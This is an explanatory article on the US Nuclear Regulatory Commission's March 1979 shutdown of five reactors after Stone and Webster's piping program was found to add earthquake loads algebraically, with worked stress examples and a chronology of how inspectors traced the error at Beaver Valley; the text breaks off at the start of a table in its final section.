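# The 1979 shutdown of five US nuclear reactors over an error in earthquake calculations for piping

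## The five reactors and the order of 13 March 1979

On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, ordered five power reactors in the eastern United States to go into cold shutdown within 48 hours, or to remain shut down if they already were. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, James A. FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm responsible for the plants' safety piping had checked much of it with a computer program that let some earthquake loads cancel others, so the pipes might be less able to withstand an earthquake than the plants' licences assumed. The NRC based the order entirely on calculations, since no pipe had failed and no earthquake had struck.

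Cold shutdown means the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is at or below about 200°F (93°C), too cool to boil even at atmospheric pressure. Reaching this state takes hours, and a reactor that has only just stopped is still far from safe.

### Cooling a reactor that has stopped

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and water flowing through the core carries that heat away to make steam for a turbine. Operators or automatic equipment can stop the chain reaction in seconds by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the core keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power. The order for Surry 1, which Denton (1979) signed as the NRC's director of reactor regulation, gives that reactor's licensed limit as 2,441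 megawatts of heat. Its core would therefore still produce around 160 megawatts just after a shutdown from full power, and roughly 10 megawatts a day later. If no water carries that heat away, the metal tubes around the fuel fail and the fuel eventually melts.

The pipes matter most when something has already gone wrong. The NRC inherited its basic rules on this from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a set of 55 requirements from 1971, defines the accident that designers had most in mind, the loss-of-coolant accident, as a break in the reactor's cooling circuit that lets water out faster than the normal make-up system can replace it. The definition includes breaks up to a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe, in which the pipe breaks completely in two and water pours from both ends.

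Criterion 34 requires a system to remove decay heat after a shutdown. Criterion 35 separately requires emergency core cooling, which must deliver water quickly enough after any loss-of-coolant accident to prevent fuel damage that would obstruct further cooling. The problem was first found at Beaver Valley, in pipes belonging to the safety injection system, which forces water into the reactor in such an emergency.

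The need to keep hot, pressurised water inside the pipes also explains why the NRC insisted on cold shutdown. Witnesses for Stone and Webster, which had designed the piping, told congressional committees that the agency could have cut the reactors' power, set up an earthquake watch or put more people on site. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, replied in a letter to Congressman John Dingell that a reactor at lower power holds its water at the same temperature and pressure, so the stresses in the pipes would be no lower (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). Nobody could forecast earthquakes well enough for a watch to work, and even a successful warning would have done little to help the plant withstand the shaking. Hendrie allowed that extra staff might help in recovering from damage, but he thought the benefit hard to establish.

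### Why backups may fail together

Reactor designers provide several barriers and several ways of doing each essential job, an approach known as defence in depth. The criteria for decay heat removal and emergency cooling both require the system to work even if one component fails. This approach is very effective against unrelated faults. As a hypothetical example, if each of two emergency pumps failed to start once in a hundred attempts, for unrelated reasons, both would fail together about once in ten thousand.

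The assumption behind that multiplication fails in an earthquake, which shakes both pumps and their pipes at the same time. If the same faulty method understated the loads on both sets of pipes, a shock strong enough to break one may well break the other. The chance of losing both pumps is then close to the chance of such an earthquake, and the second pump adds very little protection. The same shock could also break the main cooling circuit, making the emergency pumps necessary.

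In a letter to a Maine businessman who had sent President Carter a telegram about the shutdowns, Denton (1979) explained that some of the suspect pipes could drain coolant from the reactor if they failed, and that the systems needed to shut the plant down safely could also be affected. The agency's main worry was that an earthquake "of not extremely low likelihood" might both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to cope with it.

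Denton himself qualified this argument when he told Congress that even identical backup systems are often in different parts of a building and do not shake identically, so one may survive where the other fails. Kenneke (1979) attached this testimony to *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* for the commissioners. How reassuring this is depends on how much reserve strength the pipes had, which nobody could state with confidence in March 1979.

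The 1971 criteria had left a gap in their treatment of common-mode failures, meaning several failures with a shared cause. They count such failures as one failure, which would seem to cover an earthquake. But the Atomic Energy Commission conceded in the same document that it had not yet settled how much redundancy cooling systems needed, and that it was still considering rules against common-mode failures for systems other than those that shut the reactor down. Designers therefore could not rely on spares to protect against earthquakes, and each safety system had to be strong enough to withstand one.

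### General Design Criterion 2 and the two design earthquakes

The NRC based its order on General Design Criterion 2, which requires structures, systems and components important to safety to withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods and similar events "without loss of capability" to perform their safety functions. Designers must start from the most severe events in the historical record for the site and its surroundings, add a margin because such records are short and imprecise, and combine the effects of the natural event with those of normal operation and of accidents. A pipe must therefore withstand its own weight, its internal pressure and the earthquake's forces at the same time.

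Engineers use calculations to check whether a power station complies with the earthquake rules, because they cannot shake a finished one. The calculations need a specified earthquake, and the rules require two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) defines both, and these definitions were already in the regulations at the time of the shutdown.

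- The **design basis earthquake**, or safe shutdown earthquake, produces the strongest ground motion for which the essential safety equipment must keep working. The cooling circuit must stay intact, operators must be able to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut, and the plant must still be able to prevent or limit accidents that would expose people outside to radiation.
- The **operating basis earthquake** is smaller, one that could reasonably be expected at the site during the plant's working life. Everything needed for continued safe operation must come through it in working order. If the shaking exceeds this level, the plant has to shut down, and its owner must show that it has suffered no functional damage before it restarts.

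The larger earthquake is the one that matters for safety, and the 1979 dispute focused on it. The siting criteria direct an applicant to list the region's historical earthquakes, tie them where possible to geological structures within 200 miles, and assume that the worst of them happens at the point on its structure nearest to the plant. The result is a severe earthquake chosen by judgement, with no stated probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* acknowledges that estimates of how often such shaking would recur played no part in the original design of the five plants, and the agency calculated them only afterwards.

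Designers express the strength of the shaking as a peak ground acceleration, in fractions of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.15 g, the sideways force on a rigid object fixed to the ground equals 15 percent of its weight. The force on a pipe high in a building may be considerably greater, because the building sways and can amplify the motion. For all five reactors, the designers set the vertical acceleration at two-thirds of the horizontal.

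### The plants

The horizontal accelerations in the table come from the answers to Senator Hart. The electrical outputs come from *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press that put the total at 4,107 megawatts. Agency papers of the period sometimes rate Maine Yankee at 830 megawatts and each Surry unit at 788.

| Reactor | State | Owner | Type | Output (MW) | Design basis earthquake | Operating basis earthquake | Status on 13 March |
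|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | Pennsylvania | Duquesne Light Company and other utilities | Pressurised water | 852 | 0.125 g | 0.06 g | Off power since 9 March |
| FitzPatrick | New York | Power Authority of the State of New York | Boiling water | 821 | 0.15 g | 0.08 g | Operating |
| Maine Yankee | Maine | Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company | Pressurised water | 790 | 0.10 g | 0.05 g | Operating |
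| Surry 1 | Virginia | Virginia Electric and Power Company | Pressurised water | 822 | 0.15 g | 0.07 g | Operating |
| Surry 2 | Virginia | Virginia Electric and Power Company | Pressurised water | 822 | 0.15 g | 0.07 g | Down for steam generator repairs |

In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. The hot water flows through thin tubes in large vessels called steam generators, where its heat turns water in a second circuit to steam. In a boiling water reactor, water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Both types depend on pipes to keep the core covered with water and need emergency cooling if a large pipe breaks, so the difference matters little here.

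The NRC's orders covered five reactors but took only three off the grid. These were FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and Surry 1, with about 2,430 megawatts between them, some 60 percent of the total in the press reports. Surry 2 was already out of service, and its order only required the owner to keep it there. Duquesne Light had suspended power operation at Beaver Valley on 9 March, the day after the cause of the discrepancy became clear, and had held the reactor in hot standby over the weekend, producing no power but with its water still hot. All five were due to be at or below 200°F by the late evening of 15 March.

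### Who was responsible for what

Each plant had a licensee, the company or public authority that held its operating licence and answered to the NRC for its safety. Duquesne Light ran Beaver Valley and took just under half of its output, while partner utilities took the rest. A licensee of that era usually bought the reactor from a supplier and hired an architect-engineer to design most of the rest of the plant, including the buildings and much of the piping.

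Stone and Webster, of Boston, was the architect-engineer for all five reactors, including one on the Ohio River and one on the coast of Maine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) states that the firm had used the same faulty part of its program on safety piping at all five. The error therefore affected four utilities. When the orders went out, the staff believed that no other reactors were involved. William Russell, who managed the staff's work on the shutdowns, recalled this in late June at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979). By then the agency knew that other reactors were involved.

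Inspectors from the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement worked out of regional offices, visiting plants and following up the reports that licensees had to file. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, under Harold Denton, judged whether a design was adequate and could recommend or issue orders about a licence. Five commissioners oversaw both offices. In March 1979 they were Hendrie, the chairman, Victor Gilinsky, Richard Kennedy, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne. Denton concluded that public safety required the shutdown, and after the commissioners agreed, he signed the orders on the NRC's behalf. These were show-cause orders, which required each licensee to explain why it should not reanalyse the piping, make any necessary repairs and stay shut in the meantime.

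The order came 15 days before the accident at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, which began on 28 March. There the chain reaction stopped within seconds of the first fault, but coolant escaped through a stuck valve, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and decay heat melted about half the core. The earthquake order had not covered that plant. Time's *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks*, which appeared between the two events, compared the order with *The China Syndrome*, a new film in which power company executives easily outwit the regulator, and suggested that worried filmgoers should find the order reassuring. The reanalysis of the pipes, most of the congressional questioning and all the restarts came after the accident, when the agency and the public understood much better what a loss of coolant could do.

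## How the code added earthquake loads, and where it went wrong

An earthquake shakes a pipe vertically and in two horizontal directions at once. Engineers in the 1970s usually calculated the effect of each direction separately and then combined the results, and the error was in how they were combined. Suppose horizontal shaking puts a peak load of +10 on a pipe support and vertical shaking puts a peak load of −8, with the signs showing opposite directions. The nuclear industry had three ways of combining such loads into a single figure.

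| Method | Rule for loads R₁, R₂, R₃ | Result for +10 and −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic summation | R₁ + R₂ + R₃, keeping the signs | 2 |
| Absolute summation | R₁ + R₂ + R₃, treating every load as positive | 18 |
| Square root of the sum of the squares (SRSS) | √(R₁² + R₂² + R₃²) | 12.8 |

Adding loads of +10 and −8 to get 2 is right only if both loads peak at the same instant. If the +10 arrives while the other load is passing through zero, the support has to carry 10, and one designed for 2 may fail. Stone and Webster's program added loads algebraically, keeping their plus and minus signs, even though an earlier step had discarded their timing.

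### From the ground to the pipe

The calculation starts from a response spectrum, a curve that describes an earthquake by its effect on simple oscillators. An oscillator here is a weight on a spring, with some friction. If its natural frequency is ω and its damping ζ, a ground acceleration a(t) moves it according to

u″ + 2ζωu′ + ω²u = −a(t)

where u is the weight's movement relative to the ground and each prime marks a rate of change over time. An engineer solves this for many values of ω, keeps the greatest size that u reaches in each case, and plots those peaks against frequency. The curve then gives the strongest response of anything with a natural frequency of, say, five cycles per second. It does not give the moment when that response occurs, or its direction.

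Pipes hang from buildings, so the next step was to calculate how the building would move. *Seismic Design*, an appendix to a later edition of Beaver Valley 1's safety report, describes the method used for the containment, the concrete building around the reactor. For horizontal motion, the analysts modeled it as 13 weights joined by springs, with more springs underneath for the soil. From such a model they could calculate the shaking at each floor and draw a new spectrum for it, called an amplified or floor response spectrum. A building amplifies motion close to its own natural frequencies. In Beaver Valley's original floor spectra, the peaks were below 10 cycles per second and most of the amplification was below 20, according to Stone and Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979).

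Analysts then treat the pipe in much the same way. They concentrate its weight, and that of its valves, at a series of points and join the points with springs as stiff as the pipe between them. With the weights in a matrix M and the stiffnesses in a matrix K, the pipe's modes of vibration are the solutions of

Kφ = ω²Mφ

A mode is a shape φ in which the whole pipe swings at one frequency, with every part moving in fixed proportion to every other part. A guitar string's modes produce its fundamental note and overtones. Stone and Webster's report lists frequencies from 3.3 to 24 cycles per second for 17 of the Beaver Valley pipe models. All but one are below 20, the range in which the buildings did most of their amplifying of the earthquake's motion.

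Each mode behaves like a single oscillator, which is what makes the spectrum useful. For shaking in one direction, the peak amplitude of a mode is

q = Γ × S(ω)

where S(ω) is the value of the floor spectrum at the mode's frequency. The participation factor Γ measures how strongly shaking in that direction drives that mode, and it can be positive or negative. The program converts each amplitude into forces and bending moments along the pipe. A pipe with ten important modes therefore has 30 separate peaks for each moment at each point, one for every pairing of a mode with a direction, and the analyst must reduce them to one.

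The last step compares the resulting stress with the allowable stress, the limit set by the engineering code. At Beaver Valley, the combined stress from internal pressure, dead weight and the design basis earthquake could not exceed 1.8 times S<sub>h</sub>, the code's basic allowable stress for the pipe's material when hot. For the smaller operating basis earthquake, the limit was 1.2 times S<sub>h</sub>. One feedwater pipe in the reanalysis had an S<sub>h</sub> of 15,000 pounds per square inch (psi), so its limit in the larger earthquake was 27,000 psi. Pressure and weight accounted for 4,832 psi, and the earthquake brought the total to 20,232 psi. The earthquake supplied about three quarters of the stress in this pipe, so a mistake in combining earthquake loads would have changed the total by nearly the same proportion.

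### Why signs need timing

The spectrum supplies only sizes, and the plus and minus signs come from the participation factors and the mode shapes. A sign shows which way the pipe would bend if the ground moved in the direction the analyst had labelled positive. But an earthquake shakes back and forth, and the spectrum is the same for a push east as for a push west. If the analyst had labelled west as positive, the +10 in the first example would have been −10, and algebraic summation would have given 18 instead of 2 for the same pipe in the same earthquake.

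SRSS removes this dependence on labels. For two loads,

(R₁ + R₂)² = R₁² + R₂² + 2R₁R₂

and if the loads are unrelated in time, the last term is as likely to be negative as positive and averages out to zero. In the example, the average of 2² and 18² is 164, and the square root of 164 is 12.8. The result is an estimate of the likely peak. Only absolute summation gives a ceiling, and it is usually too pessimistic because the separate peaks seldom coincide.

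Algebraic summation is correct when the timing is known. In a time-history analysis, the computer follows the pipe through the earthquake in small steps and calculates the load from each direction at each step. The signs then describe what is happening at that instant, and loads that oppose each other really do cancel:

R(t) = R₁(t) + R₂(t) + R₃(t)

The program adds the loads at every step, then searches the whole record for the largest total. Suppose the first load peaks at +10 after four seconds, when the second is +5, and the second peaks at −8 after nine seconds, when the first is −1. The totals at those two moments are +15 and −9, and neither can be calculated from the peaks alone. SRSS would be somewhat low in this case. In the notice that classed the episode as an "abnormal occurrence", the NRC (1979) stated that algebraic summation is acceptable only if the "time phasing" of the loads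 is known.

Time-history analysis takes much more work, so engineers have generally kept it for major equipment. The rules for everything else are in Regulatory Guide 1.92, first issued in December 1974. Its third revision, the NRC's *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis* (2012), prescribes SRSS for the three directions because their peaks are very unlikely to coincide. It also allows a simpler rule, adding 40 percent of each of the other loads to the largest, so loads of 10 and 8 combine to 13.2.

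The guide does keep the signs in one part of the calculation. In modes with high enough frequencies, the pipe follows the floor rather than swinging on its own. These modes all peak together, so the guide calls for adding their responses algebraically under any one direction of shaking. The peaks of modes with similar frequencies are only partly linked, and the guide gives formulas for how strongly. For well-separated modes, the formulas reduce to SRSS.

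### A worked example: ADLPIPE

Figures from ADLPIPE, a different program that used the same technique, show the effect. ADLPIPE came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The firm believed it was the only program of its kind open to the public between 1968 and 1973. In April 1979, Irving Dingwell of the firm sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a memorandum on the program's history, which the commission attached to its answers to Senator Hart.

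Dingwell's method, which he had documented in 1969, added the three directions at the very start, in the amplitude of each mode:

q = Γ<sub>x</sub>S<sub>x</sub> + Γ<sub>y</sub>S<sub>y</sub> + Γ<sub>z</sub>S<sub>z</sub>

He did this because he pictured an earthquake moving along a single line, perhaps square to one wall of a building that stood at an angle to the model's axes. A user would enter such an earthquake by splitting it into components along the axes. The components would rise and fall together as parts of one motion, so adding them with their signs would correctly reconstruct that motion. But if a user entered separate earthquakes for all three directions and ran the program once, it would still treat them as a single diagonal motion, and the effects of one could cancel those of another. Dingwell pointed out that users could avoid this by running each direction separately and combining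 the results themselves.

An appendix to the memorandum, which Dingwell had first circulated in 1974, contains a worked example for a pipe with three modes. The table gives the bending moment about the z-axis at one point, with fractions dropped.

| Mode | Shaking along x | Shaking along y | Shaking along z | Algebraic sum | SRSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,221 | 217,557 | 38,498 | 323,276 | 230,936 |
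| 2 | 2,882 | −16,774 | 89,758 | 75,866 | 91,357 |
| 3 | 1,426,756 | −418,883 | −124,098 | 883,775 | 1,492,144 |

In mode 3, the shaking along y and z appears to cancel more than a third of the moment caused by shaking along x, and the algebraic sum is 41 percent below the SRSS figure. But this reduction depends on arbitrary signs. Reversing the sign of z alone gives 1,131,971, reversing y gives 1,721,541, and reversing x gives 1,969,737. The spectra give no basis for choosing among these three results and the original, and the program happened to report the smallest. The SRSS figure is exactly the root mean square of all four.

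In mode 1 all three signs agree, so the loads do not cancel and the algebraic sum is 40 percent larger than SRSS. The method therefore did not always understate the load. For three loads within one mode, its result can lie anywhere between zero and about 1.7 times the SRSS figure. Overestimates at some points do not make up for underestimates at others, because a pipe has to meet its limit at every point, and extra strength at one elbow does not help a weak support further along.

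ADLPIPE combined the different modes by SRSS, which reduced the effect. The total for all three modes and the moments about all three axes is 1,218,031 if the directions are added algebraically and 1,761,701 if they are combined by SRSS, so the algebraic method understated the correct total by 31 percent. Dingwell thought totals over several modes would generally stay within 33 percent of the SRSS result. His example falls just inside that range, but one sample pipe is weak evidence for a general rule.

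Whether an error of this size matters depends on how far a pipe's stress is below its limit. The Beaver Valley feedwater pipe had an earthquake stress of 15,400 psi, calculated by an accepted method. If that figure had come from a program that understated it as much as ADLPIPE did in the sample, the true earthquake stress would have been about 22,300 psi. Pressure and weight would have brought the total to about 27,100 psi, just over the limit of 27,000.

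### PIPESTRESS, SHOCK 2 and NUPIPE

Stone and Webster's own program was PIPESTRESS, which some documents call PSTRESS. The fault was in its earthquake subroutine, a self-contained part of the program called SHOCK 2. The firm had run 63 pipe models through it for Surry 1 alone. Designers generally used a simplified hand method for pipes of six inches or less, so the program dealt mainly with larger ones.

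According to the NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), SHOCK 2 kept the positive and negative signs when it added a pipe's horizontal responses to the different directions of shaking, and it did the same with the vertical responses. A pipe with bends may move up and down when the ground moves sideways as well as when it moves vertically, and adding the responses with their signs allowed one of these movements to cancel the other.

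For this reason the error mattered much more in some pipes than in others. If horizontal shaking moves a pipe only horizontally and vertical shaking moves it only vertically, the two movements cannot cancel. According to the NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), a bulletin to all reactor owners, large differences were likely in runs of pipe where each kind of shaking produces both kinds of movement. The agency expected the greatest differences in supports, restraints and welded attachments, but thought a substantial number of places in the pipes themselves could also be highly stressed.

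SHOCK 2 combined loads first within each mode and then between modes, and applied the resulting forces to the pipe as if they were steady. The same calculation included the movement of the pipe's anchors, the fixed points at its ends, which an earthquake may shift by different amounts. SHOCK 2 moved the anchors in all three directions at once. Because the calculation was linear, this was equivalent to adding the results for the three directions with their signs, so anchor loads could cancel too. For the reanalysis, Stone and Webster calculated each direction of anchor movement separately, combined the three results by SRSS, and added the combined result in full to the loads from the shaking.

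By 1978 the firm was using a newer program, NUPIPE. Stone and Webster's *Revised Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1980), which covers Surry 1, explains that NUPIPE combined loads within each mode by a modified form of SRSS that always came out higher than the NRC's approved version, and combined the modes by ordinary SRSS. The firm also had SHOCK 3, a corrected successor to SHOCK 2. (The NRC tested the replacement codes before relying on them.)

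Comparing the old and new stresses calculated for Surry does not show how large the error was. The total stress in one low-head safety injection pipe fell from 29,290 to 10,733 psi between the two analyses, while that in one auxiliary feedwater pipe rose from 8,568 to 24,530 psi. Stone and Webster warned against comparing such figures. The new analysis used different models of the pipes and, in most cases, different floor spectra. It also followed the pipes as surveyed in 1979, which sometimes differed from the original design, and NUPIPE let supports flex slightly where SHOCK 2 had treated them as rigid. The changes in stress therefore combine the effect of correcting the summation error with the effects of several other corrections, some of which had the opposite effect.

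Outsiders had little chance of spotting the flaw because Stone and Webster regarded its programs as trade secrets and asked the NRC to withhold the listings from the public. One reason it gave was that SHOCK 2 and SHOCK 3 had been expensive to develop, according to a letter from the NRC (1979). The firm's own records were also incomplete. It had to reconstruct the listing of an earlier subroutine, SHOCK 1, from the machine-readable version and a listing of SHOCK 2. In May, Stone and Webster (1979) wrote to Denton to supply a section that the reconstruction had left out.

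Arthur D. Little gave its customers the program listings and published the details of its method, but this openness did not guarantee that the code was correct. The company also checked ADLPIPE against hand calculations and published test results. Such checks are good at finding errors in how a program carries out its method, but they may well miss a fault in the method itself, particularly if the test problem applies shaking in only one direction.

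### Mistake or outdated practice

Duquesne Light had defended the old program three months before the shutdown. In a report to the NRC on 6 December 1978, it described the methods in PSTRESS as accepted techniques for plants of Beaver Valley 1's generation. Regulatory Guide 1.92 had since called for more conservative combinations, but the company noted that this applied only to plants whose applications the agency had docketed after April 1975. On this view, SHOCK 2 contained no mistake because it followed the accepted practice of its time.

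In its answers to Senator Hart, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged that no official guidance on combining earthquake loads had existed when it and its predecessor reviewed these plants. Some design firms had used algebraic summation, others SRSS and others absolute summation. The NRC accepted that the algebraic method had been the state of the art for part of the industry, but called it "clearly unacceptable today". It also admitted that when it issued the guide in December 1974, its staff did not check whether older plants had used methods that the guide ruled out.

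The commissioners heard both views at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefing in June 1979. By then the staff had traced algebraic summation to several firms' programs. Victor Gilinsky could find no justification for it and thought it odd that so many expert organisations had made the same error. Hendrie joked about a "lemming-like force". Larry Shao, a member of the research staff, answered that no one had done dynamic analysis of piping some 15 years earlier, that engineers had been trying out methods, and that the agency had taken no position before 1972. One Westinghouse program descended from ADLPIPE, but as far as William Russell knew, the other firms had developed theirs independently. Gilinsky granted that methods change, but algebraic summation still seemed to him "dead wrong". Shao replied that people might say the same of 1979's methods in ten years.

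The guide's later history supports Gilinsky on combining the three directions, the step that SHOCK 2 got wrong. The 2012 edition keeps the SRSS rule of 1976 for this step and adds the 40 percent rule as an alternative. The NRC has, however, considerably revised its advice on combining modes, as Shao expected.

Engineers also had the reasoning they needed at the time. Dingwell explained in the 1974 appendix that ADLPIPE combined modes by SRSS because nothing was known about their relative timing. The same argument applies to three independent directions of shaking, and Dingwell made it there too, writing that an earthquake "realistically" acts as three different earthquakes. Dingwell nevertheless kept the algebraic method, described the program as unconservative but realistic, and promised other techniques once the profession reached a consensus. In February 1977, ADLPIPE gained an option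 that followed the guide.

The method was physically wrong for the way designers used it, but it was also common practice. In ADLPIPE, at least, it was a deliberate choice rather than a programming error. The April 1979 bulletin similarly describes the technique as an "incorrect treatment" that nobody had recognised as such when the original analyses were done. These facts bear on how much blame Stone and Webster deserved, but they could not settle whether the reactors were safe to run, because General Design Criterion 2 requires the pipes to withstand the earthquake whether or not their designer followed common practice.

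The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had come very close to finding the problem. It was the first large attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents numerically, and it used Surry as its model of a pressurised water reactor and checked the plant's earthquake design. The study called the way of combining forces from different directions "not correct". But it assumed that the program added the absolute values, which would have overstated the loads, and concluded that the method erred on the safe side. Surry's owner made no changes to the plant's earthquake protection as a result.

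## How the error was found at Beaver Valley

One test run with opposing loads would have shown the reviewers for the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) that the program used to analyze Surry's pipes kept the plus and minus signs when it added earthquake loads, so opposing loads offset each other.

Their review covered the earthquake design of 30 items at the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answers to Senator Hart. They judged 25 adequate and had too little information to judge the other five, which included the electrical switchgear and the nozzles of the main coolant pumps. They expected three items, including the low-head safety injection pumps, to survive an earthquake but with less margin than usual, because of errors in the stress calculations or because the earthquake tests were incomplete or missing.

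The NRC's staff had also begun work that might have caught the error. In 1973 they noticed how many different stress programs the industry was using, and planned standard problems that applicants for licences would solve with their own programs. Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the correct answers. By December 1977 five problems were in print, including one on a complete two-loop cooling circuit in an earthquake, according to a summary that the NRC (1979) sent to Congressman Dingell. But the staff meant the problems for companies seeking new licences, and Beaver Valley and Surry already had licences.

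### Heavier valves and a misapplied hand calculation

In 1978 Stone and Webster was preparing a change to Beaver Valley's safety injection system. The NRC had required the change to correct a weakness unrelated to earthquakes. The pumps needed more pressure at their inlets to keep water from boiling as they drew it in. The firm's engineers entered the system's six-inch pipes into NUPIPE, their newer program, to get the data for this work.

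Meanwhile, in May 1978, Westinghouse told the firm that some check valves in the same pipes were heavier than the original analysis assumed. A check valve lets water through in one direction only, and a heavier one puts more load on its pipe in an earthquake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its information notice that the manufacturer, Velan, had shown the wrong weight on its drawings. The correction applied to 14 valves.

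When the engineers added the extra weight to the NUPIPE model, they found that neither the pipes nor their hangers needed changing. But they also discovered that the original designers had misapplied the simplified, chart-based hand method, and that the pipes were locally overstressed at several anchors. The NRC was unsure whether the engineers noticed this while planning the modification or while checking the valves.

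To design a repair, they ran two programs on the same pipes. NUPIPE calculated much higher stresses than PIPESTRESS, which the firm had used for two of the six safety injection lines when it checked them as built in 1974. The summation error accounted for much of the difference, but most of the correspondence over the next five months was about the hand calculations.

### Duquesne Light's three reports

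Stone and Webster told the station about the hand-calculation error on 2 October 1978. The station's managers asked for more detail then, and again at a meeting on 13 October and on 23 October. On 25 October the firm told them that one safety injection line would be significantly overstressed, and Duquesne Light telephoned the NRC's regional office. Company staff gave these dates from memory the following March, but the NRC's chronology dates the call to 26 October.

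The company reported the problem in writing on 27 October and attributed it to hand calculations. Only one of six flow paths exceeded the piping code's limits. The regional office told headquarters that five points could exceed the allowable stress if the safety injection system had to work during the design basis earthquake. It also said the owner would correct the supports before the reactor started up in mid-November.

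Duquesne Light withdrew the warning on 9 November, when the station's superintendent, J. A. Werling, wrote to the NRC that the original report "was erroneous". The company had thought that the designers calculated the stresses only by hand, but someone had later calculated them by computer and found them acceptable. That computer calculation was evidently the 1974 check with PIPESTRESS, so the company had relied on the faulty program when it withdrew the warning. A week later the regional office told headquarters that no piping was inadequately supported.

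The full report, on 6 December, changed the account again. One line did need a redesigned support and an added snubber after all. A snubber is a device that lets a pipe move slowly with heat but holds it against sudden motion. The company said this work was complete. It blamed the overstress on differences between PIPESTRESS and the chart method, and in an attachment it also compared PIPESTRESS with NUPIPE. It explained that the two models had similar geometry but distributed the pipe's mass differently and gave the supports different stiffnesses. They also used different methods of "force summation", and NUPIPE's was more conservative.

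This was the first written clue to the real cause, but it was easy to overlook. Duquesne Light listed it after two routine modelling differences and did not explain how either program added the forces. The company also presented the older method as accepted practice for a plant of Beaver Valley's age. A reader could reasonably conclude that NUPIPE's method included an extra safety margin, and miss that PIPESTRESS let real loads cancel.

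The company had also looked for other pipes with the hand-calculation error. It identified 103 lines, between two and a half and six inches across, that had been designed by the hand method. It reviewed 55 of them and found them acceptable. For the other 48 it relied on the 1974 results from PIPESTRESS, the program that contained the error in earthquake calculations, and called those results acceptable too.

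### The regional inspector

Three days after signing the orders, Denton told a congressional hearing that an NRC inspector who had pursued the discrepancy deserved much of the credit for bringing the error to his attention. The NRC's chronology gives the inspector's office, Region I in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, but not his name.

His first visit to Beaver Valley to follow up the report lasted from 31 October to 3 November. He asked what assurance there was that the error affected only the points already identified, only the safety injection system and only this plant. He was asking about the hand calculations, since nobody at the NRC yet suspected the computer program. The same questions applied to the program, and by March there was no such assurance on any of them.

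Inspectors returned from 14 to 17 November, after Duquesne Light had withdrawn its warning, and found no further information at the site. The inspector telephoned on 30 November and on 1, 4 and 5 December, and the full report arrived on 6 December. On 11 December he called the station again, then asked the Beaver Valley project manager in Denton's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation for someone to discuss the technical questions with informally. A contact there called him three days later.

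From 18 to 20 December he went back to the site and reviewed Stone and Webster's detailed report with representatives of both companies. On 22 December he took his remaining questions to the staff in Denton's office, and they agreed there might be a problem.

The inspector kept the question open despite two good reasons to drop it, although he did not find the summation error himself. The first reason was a letter withdrawing the original report, and the second was a longer letter describing the repairs as finished.

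### From the regional office to Denton's engineers

Only Denton's office could judge whether a method of analysis was sound, so on 18 January 1979 Region I sent a memorandum asking the headquarters of the Office of Inspection and Enforcement to forward the matter there. Region I wanted someone to reconcile the two sets of results and make sure that the design methods were "neither incorrect nor unconservative". It also raised the need for Duquesne Light to review any other piping that a bad calculation might have affected.

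The inspector gave the project manager a copy on 23 January. When the two spoke again, around 2 February, they found that headquarters had not formally transferred responsibility. The project manager then filed a request for help from the engineers who dealt with operating reactors. On 5 February headquarters told the inspector that Denton's office was working on the problem and that the formal transfer would follow. The next entry in the chronology is for 1 March.

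On that day NRC staff held a conference call with Duquesne Light and Stone and Webster and asked for a computer run, the printed record of the program's calculation for a particular pipe. Stone and Webster refused to send one because its policy was not to hand over proprietary data. It agreed instead to bring a run to the NRC's offices in Bethesda, Maryland, for the staff to look at there.

The NRC had repeatedly contacted both companies about the disagreement between the programs. It later said these enquiries had failed because not having the actual runs created a "communications" problem. This is plausible because a run showing the load from each direction would have let an engineer check the addition in minutes. But the chronology lists no request for a run before 1 March, more than four months after the first report. Stone and Webster gave the NRC the listings of five of its programs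 on 6 April, more than three weeks after the shutdown order.

### The meeting of 8 March

The NRC staff went into the meeting believing both programs were acceptable. They expected to find that someone had modelled the pipes differently or entered the wrong data, much as Duquesne Light's December report had suggested. Instead, they learned that PIPESTRESS added earthquake loads with their positive or negative signs, and they immediately told their managers.

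The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave two accounts of how the error was found. In its information notice, it wrote that its staff learned of the summation by examining a sample run. In its abnormal-occurrence notice, it wrote that Duquesne Light told the staff what had caused the difference. Both may be true, but if the company brought the explanation to the NRC, someone outside the agency had already worked it out, so it is important to know when.

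### Where the time went

Senator Hart asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess the reasons for any delay. The NRC replied that its staff had acted according to how significant they thought the safety issue was, given the information they had at the time. It attached a chronology, and by its dates, 133 days passed between the first report and the meeting.

| Period | Days | Main activity |
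|---|---|---|
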